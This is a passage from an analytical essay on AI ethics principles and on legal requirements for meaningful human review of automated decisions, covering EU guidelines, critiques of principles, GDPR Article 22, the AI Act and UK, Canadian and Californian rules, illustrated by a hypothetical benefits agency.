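Other recommendations would help people who have already been harmed. Floridi and colleagues suggest an "AI ombudsperson" to ensure that allegedly unfair uses of AI are audited, a guided complaints process like the one for freedom of information requests, and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI product. They say that any system of redress must clearly and comprehensively allocate accountability to people, organisations or both. The woman who lost six weeks of payments could then hold the agency to account without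 finding out which employee was at fault. But the wording would also allow all the accountability to be placed on the reviewer, so much would depend on who drew up the allocation.

They also want governments to assess whether civil courts can deal with harms from AI, and to develop procedures that let courts scrutinise algorithmic decisions. These procedures might include disclosing sensitive commercial information. Where disclosure would be too dangerous, for instance to national security, they suggest building in technical solutions such as zero-knowledge proofs, which Kroll and colleagues had proposed.

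Together, these bodies would give claimants several forums in Bovens's sense. Floridi and colleagues did not expect them to appear quickly. They note that experience before the digital age suggests society can take a couple of decades to rebalance rights and protections after a new technology arrives.

### The EU guidelines

The principles reached European policy much faster than that. The Commission had appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI, which included Floridi, to write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared about three weeks after the AI4People paper, adopted all five principles by name, and credited the project.

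The group instead based the principles on the fundamental rights that EU treaties protect. It gave autonomy as an example, arguing that people have inherent worth and so should be free to make choices about their own lives, which they can do only if they have enough information to give or refuse consent.

The draft is also more specific than the AI4People paper about whose autonomy is at stake. The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that consumers and users should have the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know when they are dealing with AI, to opt out and to withdraw. It also wrote that citizens dealing with government should be told of any automated treatment of their data and offered the chance to opt out. The group wanted people to be able to appeal against what an AI system had decided, or have the decision reviewed or scrutinised, in a "human-centric"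 way. On this view, people have some say in whether decisions about them are delegated to AI.

The group also stated that anyone using an AI system, particularly at work, should be allowed to deviate from what it recommends, and this would include the officer. A footnote suggests protecting employees who use AI from losing their own capacity to make decisions. It also adds a right for workers to decide, individually and collectively, how AI operates in their workplace. That right would allow the officers to challenge the quota of 100 claims a day together, which no officer can do by overriding one recommendation.

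These rights could be weak in practice. If claimants who opt out wait four months for a human assessment, few will opt out. The group itself observed that internet users give consent "without consideration". Permission to deviate from a recommendation also doesn't give the officer extra time to work out when she should.

On accountability, the draft allows different remedies. If a system misreads a medicine claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, money may be enough. For discrimination, the group thought that an explanation and an apology might be at least as important, but it was less clear about who should provide them. Another footnote ranks AI systems in five levels of autonomy. It assigns responsibility to the developer at the two lowest levels and to nobody at the three higher ones, which is roughly where Matthias would expect a responsibility gap. The footnote does not mention the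 organisation that deploys the system at any level, although the benefits agency set the threshold.

The group also treated oversight as a matter of degree. Other things being equal, a more autonomous system needs more testing and stricter governance, and people should intervene more or earlier when a system has a greater effect on society. A system that recommends songs would need much less oversight than one that stops a family's income.

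The group received more than 500 comments during the consultation and presented its final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The draft listed ten requirements alphabetically to stress that they were equally important. The final version has seven, with human agency and oversight first. According to the European Commission, systems should let people make informed decisions, and organisations can achieve oversight by keeping a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. These three approaches make very different demands on an agency.

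Accountability is the last of the seven requirements and includes auditability and accessible redress. Intelligibility falls mainly under transparency, a separate requirement that calls for explanations suited to the person concerned. The final guidelines thus divide explicability between two requirements, which I think is an improvement.

 An agency that has published an explanation cannot then claim to have provided redress as well.

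The guidelines came with a checklist, which organisations tried out between June and December 2019. In July 2020 the group issued a final version for developers and deployers to assess themselves. An agency that fills it in may discover that its officers have too little time, but it does not report this to anyone outside. The draft guidelines had stated that they were not legally binding, and critics soon attacked ethical principles in general as unenforceable. The EU's AI Act later made one part of the idea compulsory. As the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises it, high-risk systems must be designed to allow human oversight while they operate.

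### How widely organisations shared these ideas

Comparing the six documents gives some idea of how common human control and accountability were in the guidelines of the time. The table combines Floridi and colleagues' account of each document with that of Floridi and Cowls.

| Document | Explicit principle of autonomy | Terms reported under explicability |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Yes | Transparency |
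| Montreal | Yes | None quoted |
| IEEE | No | Transparency and accountability |
| European Group on Ethics | Yes | Accountability (2018 paper); transparency (2019 paper) |
| House of Lords | Yes | Intelligibility |
| Partnership on AI | No | "Understandable and interpretable" |

Four of the six documents contain an explicit principle of autonomy. Floridi and Cowls credit all six with explicability, but most of the terms they report concern understanding a system, and "accountability" appears for two documents at most. Explicability includes both how systems work and who answers for them, so a document can count towards it while covering the first in some detail and the second rather little.

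Floridi and Cowls also found all five principles in three later documents: the AI4People paper, the EU guidelines and a 2019 recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Autonomy therefore appears in seven of the nine documents and explicability in all nine. But the later three are not independent of the others. AI4People built its principles from the first six documents, the EU group, which included Floridi, largely adopted them, and the EU guidelines influenced the OECD, whose recommendation reached 42 countries. The figures are better evidence that the framework spread than that separate groups arrived at it independently. Floridi and Cowls add that all six original documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and that the framework would benefit from other perspectives.

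### The case for control at the point of delegation

The best argument for this approach is that refusing to delegate can harm people. Floridi and colleagues treat the underuse of AI as a danger alongside its misuse, and cite the public backlash against genetically modified crops as an example of how fear can hold back a technology. Suppose that officers working alone stop five valid claims in every 100, and the algorithm stops two. If officers had to decide every claim themselves, three more people in every 100 would lose their income. The decide-to-delegate model lets the agency use the better method, as long as it has good reasons and can reverse the decision.

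The model also gives control to people who can exercise it. The officer has minutes for each claim, but the director can take months to decide whether to adopt a system, using test results from thousands of claims. She can learn from an audit that the algorithm fails in one district without having to outperform it on any particular claim. The obstacles that Bainbridge and Matthias saw to supervising a machine in real time do not prevent a director from judging a system by its record.

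Finally, principles can apply where no law does. Floridi and colleagues compare obeying the law with playing a game by its rules, which is necessary but is not the same as playing well. Perhaps no statute forbids the benefits agency from setting a low threshold to save money. But the expert group planned to let organisations endorse its guidelines publicly, and an agency that had done so would have committed itself to human oversight and accessible redress. Claimants who had lost their payments could then cite that commitment and ask the director why she was still using the system.

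## The objection that principles alone change little

The agency's director could carry on as before even if claimants quoted its public commitment to her. The EU guidelines set no penalty for an agency that endorsed them and then ignored them. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and critics were asking whether these principles changed what developers and agencies did. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives probably the most careful version of the objection. Brent Mittelstadt, the first-named author of the 2016 map, had helped to organise the field he was criticising.

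### Why principles worked for doctors

AI4People took four of its five principles from medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that those principles influence doctors because medicine also has common aims and duties to patients, a professional history with settled norms, tested methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI development lacks these four features, so he sees little reason to expect the same principles to achieve as much there.

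Doctors broadly share the aim of making patients well, and law and professional codes turn that aim into a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. A private company's main fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. The supplier of the benefits algorithm sells to the agency, so the claimant is not its client. Hospitals also have budgets, and private firms develop many drugs, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. His argument fits the supplier better than the agency, since he allows that public bodies may have an implicit commitment to public service, though that commitment may have little effect in an agency with a savings target.

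Medicine has also had a long time to learn from its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct, and respect for patients' autonomy came much later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Doctors therefore have a detailed record of what counts as negligence. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never find out how their systems affected people. They have few cases to reason from, and people define words such as "fairness" in incompatible ways.

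Suppose that 40 of every 100 claims in one district are invalid, and 10 of every 100 in another. In each district the algorithm catches 80% of the invalid claims, and 80% of the claims it flags are invalid. A flag is therefore equally reliable in both districts. But the algorithm wrongly flags 8 of the 60 valid claims in the first district and only 2 of the 90 in the second, so an honest claimant is six times as likely to be flagged in the first. Two officials who had signed the same principle of fairness could disagree about whether to use this system.

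On methods, Mittelstadt argues that doctors rarely reason directly from a principle like autonomy. Ethics committees, hospital policies and earlier cases have already turned it into something usable, such as a procedure for obtaining consent. Each step of that translation needs its own justification. Everyone at the benefits agency may agree that people should oversee the algorithm but still disagree about whether the officer can overrule it and whether she should have 15 minutes for each claim.

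Finally, a negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, can expel a software engineer who breaches its code of ethics, but he can usually keep working because the job requires no licence.

Medicine acquired its institutions slowly, but it took deliberate action to create them. In the United States, for example, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 in response to the abuses at Tuskegee and elsewhere. The youth of AI development is therefore not a reason to wait for similar institutions to emerge. Mittelstadt recommends, among other measures, licensing the developers of high-risk systems and examining the ethics of organisations as well as individuals. He also says that the principles-based approach could count as a success if AI ethics produced a regulatory framework with clear duties to the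 people affected.

### Whether reading a code changes a decision

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compares 21 guidelines. Accountability appears in 17 of them, and human oversight, control or auditing in 12. He asks whether the guidelines influence what people do and answers "No, most often not". Breaking them has no serious consequences, and economic incentives easily override them.

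Hagendorff observes that the most popular principles tend to be those that engineers can solve technically, and he counts accountability among them. By Bovens's definition, accountability cannot have a technical solution, because better record-keeping software would still not give a claimant a forum that could question the agency.

His main empirical evidence is an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM's code of ethics and saw a short version of the code. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. All participants then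 considered 11 dilemmas, most based on questions developers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

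This is good evidence against a large effect, but the study was too small to exclude a modest one. On a dilemma about collecting users' data, 28% of the students with the code chose the first of the two actions, against 44% of those without it. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%. These differences may well be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, which could have hidden part of any effect. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do. Hagendorff's summary, that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero", is therefore too strong.

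The researchers also noticed that 19 students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them said they would write the cheating software. This fits Mittelstadt's view that a profession learns more from its scandals than from abstract words. But it doesn't prove that the story influenced the students, because those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

Mittelstadt cites broader research on professional codes, which similarly found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it. If that holds for AI, an agency that endorses human oversight should expect little change until somebody checks whether officers have time to do it.

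### Ethics as a way to put off regulation

Some critics suspected that companies liked ethical principles because the principles were weak. In slides for a panel at the European Parliament, Thomas Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher who was a member of the EU's expert group, complained that industry dominated the guidelines and that they no longer contained any "red lines", meaning limits that nobody may trade away for other benefits. But AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* also quotes him as calling the guidelines the best and most substantial text on the subject so far.

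Metzinger called the wider practice "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported that he meant companies cultivating ethical debate to delay or avoid regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that governments also treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulating. In an example quoted in DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, he says a member of the ethics team at the AI company Google DeepMind stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

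The charge combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that companies use ethics to look better than they are, and the DeepMind story is an example if Wagner's account is fair. The second, that talk of ethics holds back legislation, is much harder to establish. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, five years after the guidelines, so the guidelines did not prevent a law, but nobody can say whether one would have come sooner without them.

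Companies also vary considerably in how they use ethics, according to Taylor and Dencik (2020), who interviewed people in industry, activism and academia for *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns that justified criticism of corporate ethics can turn into contempt for moral argument in general. Such contempt would undermine critics of the benefits agency, because their complaint that it treats claimants unfairly is a moral argument.

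Luciano Floridi, who had chaired the AI4People committee, conceded much of the charge. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019), he listed five ways in which organisations abuse ethics:

- They "shop" for whichever principles suit what they already do.
- They "bluewash", or make themselves look more ethical than they are.
- They lobby, using ethics to delay or replace good legislation.
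- They dump ethically doubtful work in countries with weaker rules.
- They shirk, doing less ethical work where they expect less return from it.

An agency that didn't want human reviewers could cite the Asilomar principle, which lets people choose whether to delegate decisions, and ignore the EU draft, which offered citizens a chance to opt out. Floridi thought that shared public standards would make this kind of selective choice harder, and he is probably right. He is also right that a practice can be worth keeping even if some people abuse it. But shared standards do little against lobbying, because a company can endorse a standard and still argue that it makes a law unnecessary.

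### Munn's case that principles do harm

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. His criticisms of vague terms and missing penalties largely follow Mittelstadt and Hagendorff. By "isolated" he means that principles have little effect in companies whose culture ignores ethics, and on engineers whose degrees barely taught it. He cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where every participant agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices did not take it into account. Five companies are too few to represent the industry, but ignorance of the principles is an unlikely explanation for these answers.

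Munn goes further than the others in calling the turn to principles dangerous. He argues that writing principles takes limited money and expertise away from more effective work. However, he doesn't estimate how much is diverted, or give evidence that the people who write guidelines would otherwise be doing something more useful. His alternatives include audits, consultation with the groups that AI harms most, and clear lines of accountability backed by lawsuits and fines. Guidelines had already called for some of these, and AI4People recommended both audits and public participation. Auditors also need a standard, because if an audit finds that the algorithm wrongly stops more claims in one district, somebody has to explain why that is unfair.

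Defenders of guidelines can also answer the complaint about vagueness. A guideline that doesn't settle what fairness means in every case can still require the agency to choose a measure of it and publish the reasons for that choice. The agency would still make the choice, but it could no longer hide that it had made one. In the example of the two districts, honest claimants in the first could then object to a specific decision instead of debating what "fairness" means.

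Defenders can say that enforcement is a job for other institutions. They can compare principles to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that many of their own products meet European safety standards. The comparison shows that self-certification can be useful, but a false CE mark has legal consequences, so anyone who relies on the comparison has accepted the critics' point that principles alone change little.

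### An objection to explicability itself

The philosopher Scott Robbins objected to one of the principles, explicability, for a reason that better enforcement would not address. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), he argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it can do, whoever or whatever makes it. A claimant who loses her income deserves reasons even if an officer decided without a computer. Nobody needs reasons from software that sorts holiday photographs, and a general rule that AI must be explicable could deprive people of harmless and useful systems.

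The "catch" concerns decisions that do need reasons. An explanation is useful only if we already know which reasons are acceptable. If an algorithm stopped a claim because of the claimant's postcode, for example, we have to know whether a postcode is an acceptable reason. But Robbins argues that if we could list all the acceptable reasons, we could write an ordinary program that used them and would not need a learning system. Requiring explanations would then rule out machine learning in the cases where it has something to add.

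Robbins's argument strongly supports fixed rules where the law already defines who qualifies for a benefit. It is weaker elsewhere, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list the good ones or weigh them. An agency might know that nationality must not count even if it doesn't know the best way to predict overpayments. The argument also has little bearing on the accountability half of explicability, since a director can answer for choosing an opaque system by giving evidence of its results.

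### Tools for turning principles into steps

A more practical response to Mittelstadt is to supply the missing methods. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) collected existing tools and arranged them by ethical principle and stage of development. A developer who wanted to make a system more explicable during testing could look up the tools available for that purpose.

Two years later, Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) acknowledged the limits of such tools in *Ethics as a service*. Many diagnose a problem without prescribing a remedy. One might reveal that the benefits algorithm makes more mistakes in one district, but leave the agency to decide whether to retrain it, change the threshold or stop using it. Developers can also manipulate the tools or treat them as boxes to tick, so that ethics appears in the business case but is dropped by the time the system is running.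 The paper cites medicine and research as encouraging examples of fields where people have put abstract principles into practice. But Mittelstadt would say that they needed institutions to do so, and the paper's own proposal moves in that direction by combining an independent ethics board and a jointly written code with the developers' own work.

There is still not much evidence that any of this affects conduct. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) reports little sign that the tools have influenced how organisations govern AI, and calls for tools better suited to particular settings. That judgement is based on earlier research, not a new test of how companies behave. Hagendorff had listed human oversight among the principles where he found it hard to tell whether efforts were succeeding.

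### What survives once a principle becomes law

O'Hara (2026) remarks in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is no legal demand to be ethical. This is generally true, but legislators can require particular things that ethicists asked for, as the EU has done with human oversight of high-risk systems. A breach has consequences where a regulator can fine an agency for having no oversight. The charge of ethics washing also becomes much less convincing, since a company cannot easily use a principle to avoid a law that contains it, though it can still lobby for weaker wording.

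Mittelstadt's argument about translation also applies to law. "Human oversight" is no more specific in a statute than in a guideline, so someone still has to work out how many claims an officer can properly review in a day and what she must be able to see. If the law leaves this to the agency, the agency will decide under the same savings target as before.

Enforcement could make superficial compliance more common. Mittelstadt notes that people often follow codes in letter rather than spirit, and an agency facing a fine has a strong reason to produce proof that it complied. The easiest proof to produce is an officer's signature on every recommendation, including those she had no time to read. The law's definition of a genuine review determines whether the regulator has to accept these signatures.

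## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Under European Union law, an officer's signature alone is weak evidence that a person took part in a decision. Since 2018, EU data protection authorities have distinguished people who really take part from those who only appear to, and other jurisdictions have adopted similar tests. As a starting point, most of these laws let an organisation use an algorithm for serious decisions about people if a competent person with authority to change the outcome takes part.

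This position dates back at least to 1978, when a French statute barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Government agencies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. A European directive of 1995 extended a version of this milder rule to the rest of the EU, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept it.

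Requiring human review also means that legislators don't have to judge the quality of each algorithm, which would be difficult for products that change every few months. Agencies can still benefit from scores that reflect patterns an officer would miss.

### The word "solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as stopping someone's benefits. Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice treat the article as a prohibition, so it protects a claimant even if she does not invoke it.

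An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, she can demand that a human reviewer intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually need an authorising law. Germany's social code, for example, allows an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automatic procedure would miss.

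The GDPR does not define "solely". The Article 29 Working Party, then the coordinating body for Europe's data protection authorities, said in guidelines revised in February 2018 that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". Under these guidelines, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an officer press a button, though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

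The agency therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having the officer rubber-stamp recommendations. If the officer signs 100 recommendations without reading them, the agency has made 100 automated decisions and has broken the law unless one of the exceptions applies. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each member state decides whether its regulator can fine public bodies.

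The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. A benefits agency in the same position would need evidence, beyond signatures, of what its officers know and do.

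A claimant who receives a signed letter cannot easily tell whether the officer who signed it read her file. In its guidelines, the Working Party tells organisations to record how much humans are involved in decisions. This record goes in the data protection impact assessment, which an agency writes about its own system. A regulator can demand to see the assessment, but needs some reason to look.

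### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that a supplier that only calculates scores can fall under Article 22 even though somebody else decides what to do with them. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

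The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would be outside Article 22 and the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated a score it had only received.

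The case concerned contracts, but the worry about a gap in protection applies equally to a benefits agency that buys scores from a supplier. How strongly the agency's officers draw on the scores would then matter. Suppose they follow 98 of every 100 recommendations to stop a claim. They may be deferring to the score, or checking carefully and finding that it is usually right. The agency could learn more by having officers assess a sample of the same claims without seeing the score. If they stop only 70 of every 100, officers who see the score are probably relying on it heavily.

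In February 2025 the court clarified what people can learn about automated decisions made about them. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

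However, the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22. If the officer genuinely reviews a claim, the agency has a stronger argument that it need not explain the algorithm, even if the score influenced her decision. Meaningful review can therefore deprive the claimant of a right she would have had if the algorithm had decided alone.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

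In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The rewrite would also have let organisations treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

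The Commission had a reasonable point that under a strict test of necessity the contract exception would almost never apply, because a person could make almost any decision if the organisation paid for it. But under the new wording, an online lender that already employed loan officers could stop involving them in decisions, as long as customers who objected could still reach a person.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated its first compromise text on 20 February 2026. The text left out the rewrite of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the omission. A weaker version of the amendment returned two months later. The Council presidency's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explained that several governments had asked for a version that kept the prohibition. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law,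 would clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to reach the decision. The draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and keeps the recital on contracts.

The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 still applies until the two institutions adopt a final text. The dispute over contracts matters more to lenders and insurers than to the benefits agency, because a claimant's entitlement comes from a statute.

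### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also covers systems that only advise a person, so an agency cannot escape it by proving that an officer makes the final decision. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4), the people assigned to oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

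- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults. The supplier might have to tell the officer that the algorithm performs poorly for people with irregular earnings.
- Remain aware of automation bias. A warning on the screen might count towards this, whether or not it changes how she works.
- Interpret the output correctly. She needs to know whether a score of 0.83 means that 83% of similar claims were invalid, or only that this claim ranks above most others.
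- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the power to change a "stop" to a "pay".
- Intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, for example with a stop button. The agency might give this power to a supervisor, who could freeze all stops after noticing a surge in one district.

These requirements cover the design of a product. A supplier can provide a clear screen, a manual and an override button, and the officer may still have no time to use them. Article 26 deals with part of this problem by requiring the deployer, in this case the agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

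"Support" could well include enough time, since training doesn't help an officer who has no time to open the file. But the Act sets no maximum caseload, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The agency might cite this freedom to defend its quota of 100 claims. A regulator could reply that the agency may choose how to provide oversight but must still provide it. I think the regulator would have the better argument, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

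The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent, trained and authorised people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. If each person would wrongly confirm half of all false matches, and they err independently, 25 of 100 false matches would get through. As many as 50 could get through if the same poor photograph misleads them both. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

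The agency must tell the benefits claimant that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about her. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when an officer has genuinely reviewed the claim, so it partly fills the gap that the GDPR leaves. She can also complain to the authority that enforces the Act, but the Act does not entitle her to have a second person reconsider the decision.

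She will have to wait for these protections. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that the Parliament adopted a delay on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, both institutions insisted on fixed dates during the negotiations because the Commission had proposed a start date that depended on certain conditions.

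### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Council in relaxing the rule it inherited from the EU. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations may now automate significant decisions in most circumstances, provided that they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

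British law now defines a solely automated decision, a term the EU left undefined, as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same words appear in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which set parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies. Both sets of rules require anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate a person. If the benefits score is the main reason for stopping someone's benefits, the agency will need better evidence that the officer contributed to the decision.

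The definition refers to involvement in taking the decision, so an officer who restores payments after the system has stopped them does not count as involved in stopping them. The officer's later review may count as the human intervention that the claimant can request, but the decision to stop payments is still solely automated, and all the safeguards apply.

Stricter rules apply to sensitive information such as health data, which an agency can hardly avoid using when it assesses a disability benefit. A solely automated decision can use such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either needed for a contract or required or authorised by law. A disabled claimant may therefore have more protection against full automation than someone claiming because they are unemployed.

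Ministers can also issue regulations, subject to a vote in both Houses of Parliament, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to require that reviewers see the whole file. A minister under pressure to cut costs could instead declare that a quick look at the score is enough, and the officer's review would then legally count as meaningful even if she did nothing differently.

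For now, organisations have to rely largely on the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The ICO describes the reform as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's website still listed the guidance as a draft in mid-June. The ICO plans to use the guidance to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

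According to Inside Privacy's summary of the draft, human involvement must be active, not token. The reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as involvement, because it happens before the system makes any real decision. The agency therefore cannot argue that people were meaningfully involved in every stop because a manager chose the threshold. It also means the test leaves out control by the people with the most influence over the results.

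The draft would exclude from the rules any system that only applies a rule someone has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, because it does not make a "decision" in the relevant sense. This makes sense for card payments but is harder to defend for benefits. A simple program that stops every claim with a missing form might fall outside the safeguards, even though a claimant who loses her income needs to be able to tell someone that the form was lost in the post.

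The draft recognises that an automated decision covered by the rules, such as freezing someone's bank account, may be serious for some people and trivial for others. The ICO encourages organisations to provide the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can tell these groups apart.

Organisations have an incentive to describe their systems as tools that support human decisions, because these safeguards apply only to solely automated ones. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's draft assessment of the guidance's impact, reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and suggests that the figure is low because they keep humans involved. That explanation may be too generous, since the ICO found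 that employers often used this label when nobody was meaningfully involved. The assessment also counts more than 100 systems on a public register of government algorithms in November 2025, including one that scores the risk of Universal Credit claims.

### Canada and California

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. At the lower two levels, where the likely effects are reversible and fairly brief, the system may decide without direct human involvement. A person must make the final decision at the higher two, where the likely effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

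This requires a person where mistakes do the most damage. But the department answers the questions itself. It might describe a six-week stop in payments as reversible because it can repay the money, even if a claimant was evicted in the meantime. The directive also requires departments to publish the results of the assessment, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the outcome. These duties help a claimant even if the department has placed its system at the wrong level, provided she has somewhere to take her complaint.

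In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. The ban covers employment, so it would not help a benefits claimant, but a similar rule could help the officer if her agency used software to dismiss reviewers who worked too slowly. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR. A manager who confirms a dismissal without looking into it has technically taken part, so the ban's effect depends on how much involvement the law requires of him.

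California's privacy rules, completed in 2025, include a fairly precise test of human involvement. From 1 January 2027, they apply to businesses' automated handling of significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business has sufficient human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The second condition is valuable because it concerns what the reviewer does, so even a well-trained officer with full authority would fail it by signing without reading.

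The table compares what these laws give the reviewer and the person judged, and what they leave to the organisation.

| Law | The reviewer | The person judged | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision; all relevant data | Human intervention and a right to contest, if a contract or consent permits automation; other safeguards if a law does | Caseload, training and records |
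| EU AI Act | Ability to understand, interpret, override and halt the system; competence, training, authority and support | Notice and an explanation | Choice of reviewers and their caseload |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement; training, under the draft guidance | Information, representations, human intervention and a right to contest, if solely automated | Whether to automate most decisions; caseload |
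| Canadian directive | The final decision at the two higher impact levels | An explanation and information about recourse | Its answers on the system's impact |
| California privacy rules | Ability to interpret the output, analyse other information and change the decision | Notice and information; an opt-out or human appeal in many cases, if human involvement is insufficient | Whether to involve a reviewer |

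### Whether the benefits officer passes

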